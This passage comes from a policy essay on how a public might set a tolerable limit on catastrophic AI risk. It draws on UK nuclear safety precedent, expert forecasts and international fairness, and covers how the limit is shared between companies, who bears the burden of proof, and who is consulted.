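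- **The share of the risk.** The forecasts cover all the AI in the world, but a regulator licenses one model or company at a time. If ten companies could each use the whole 0.2 per cent, the total could reach about 2 per cent. Someone would have to divide the limit between them.

### Can people judge tiny probabilities?

People's estimates of extinction risk changed enormously with the questionnaire, and a limit that was equally unstable would be worthless.

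But in the example, people choose between two described plans instead of inventing a number, and the organisers calculate the limit from their choices. Comparisons also help. HSE told readers that a pound of sugar contains about a million grains, so a 1-in-a-million chance is like picking out one particular grain. The probabilities in the example aren't very small, either. A chance of 1 in 500 is close to the 1-in-600 chance that a 40-year-old British man had of dying within a year when HSE wrote. HSE put the yearly risk of death from five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend at 1 in 100.

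The limit also needs to be precise only when it is close to a forecast. If one questionnaire gave a limit of 1 in 10,000 and another gave 1 in 10 million, both would be below even the lower forecast, so the decision would be the same. If two questionnaires gave limits on either side of a forecast, the organisers would have no usable answer and should say so.

### What use is a limit without an agreed estimate?

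In 1988, nuclear regulators estimated that the yearly chance of a large release of radiation from a modern reactor was between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100,000, a tenfold range. They could work with that uncertainty because engineers could test components and designers could aim well below the limit. The two AI forecasts for 2030 differ by a factor of about twelve, and testing components cannot show which is right.

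The developer should be responsible for resolving the doubt. A British nuclear operator has to satisfy inspectors that its design is safe before building. An AI developer could similarly have to convince a panel of independent experts that the risk is below the limit. The public could decide what share of the panel must be convinced, because that depends on how cautious people want to be rather than on engineering. Requiring nine out of ten experts would protect people better than requiring half, but it could also let a few pessimists block useful technology for years.

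The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a smaller AI-driven event, one that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 62 per cent, and the median member of the public at 35 per cent. If such events happen, researchers could check whose forecasts were accurate and use the results to judge which experts to trust, though accuracy about accidents on this scale may not carry over to forecasts about the end of civilisation.

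### People outside the country consulted

Some French reactors could have caused an accident that affected southern England, but HSE could not include them in its calculations. Everyone outside the countries that build advanced AI is in a similar position to people in southern England. If the United States set a limit of 0.2 per cent, Nigerians would be exposed to a risk of the same catastrophe, although no one had asked them and they might receive fewer of the benefits.

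Even within one country, a national average can obscure the views of the people most exposed to a risk. About 60 per cent of Britain's radioactive waste was already in Copeland, in north-west England, and people there feared that their area would become the permanent site by default. Espejo records that Cumbria, the county that includes Copeland, felt disempowered by the waste committee's process. The committee recommended that communities volunteer to host the waste and be free to withdraw up to an agreed point, but no country could withdraw from a global catastrophe in this way.

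A national limit is still better than none, provided nobody treats it as the world's consent. It would at least stop a country's own companies from imposing more risk on foreigners than its citizens accept for themselves. Other countries could set stricter limits and apply them to any company that wants to do business in their markets. A global assembly could go further, if one can be created that governments trust.

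Organisers could also test whether people would accept their own rule if they were in another country's position. They could tell a random half of an American sample that the AI is American, and the other half that it is Chinese and that most of the benefits would go to China, while keeping the risk the same. If the first half accepted a risk of 0.2 per cent and the second only 0.01 per cent, Americans would be asking the rest of the world to bear twenty times the risk they would accept in its place.
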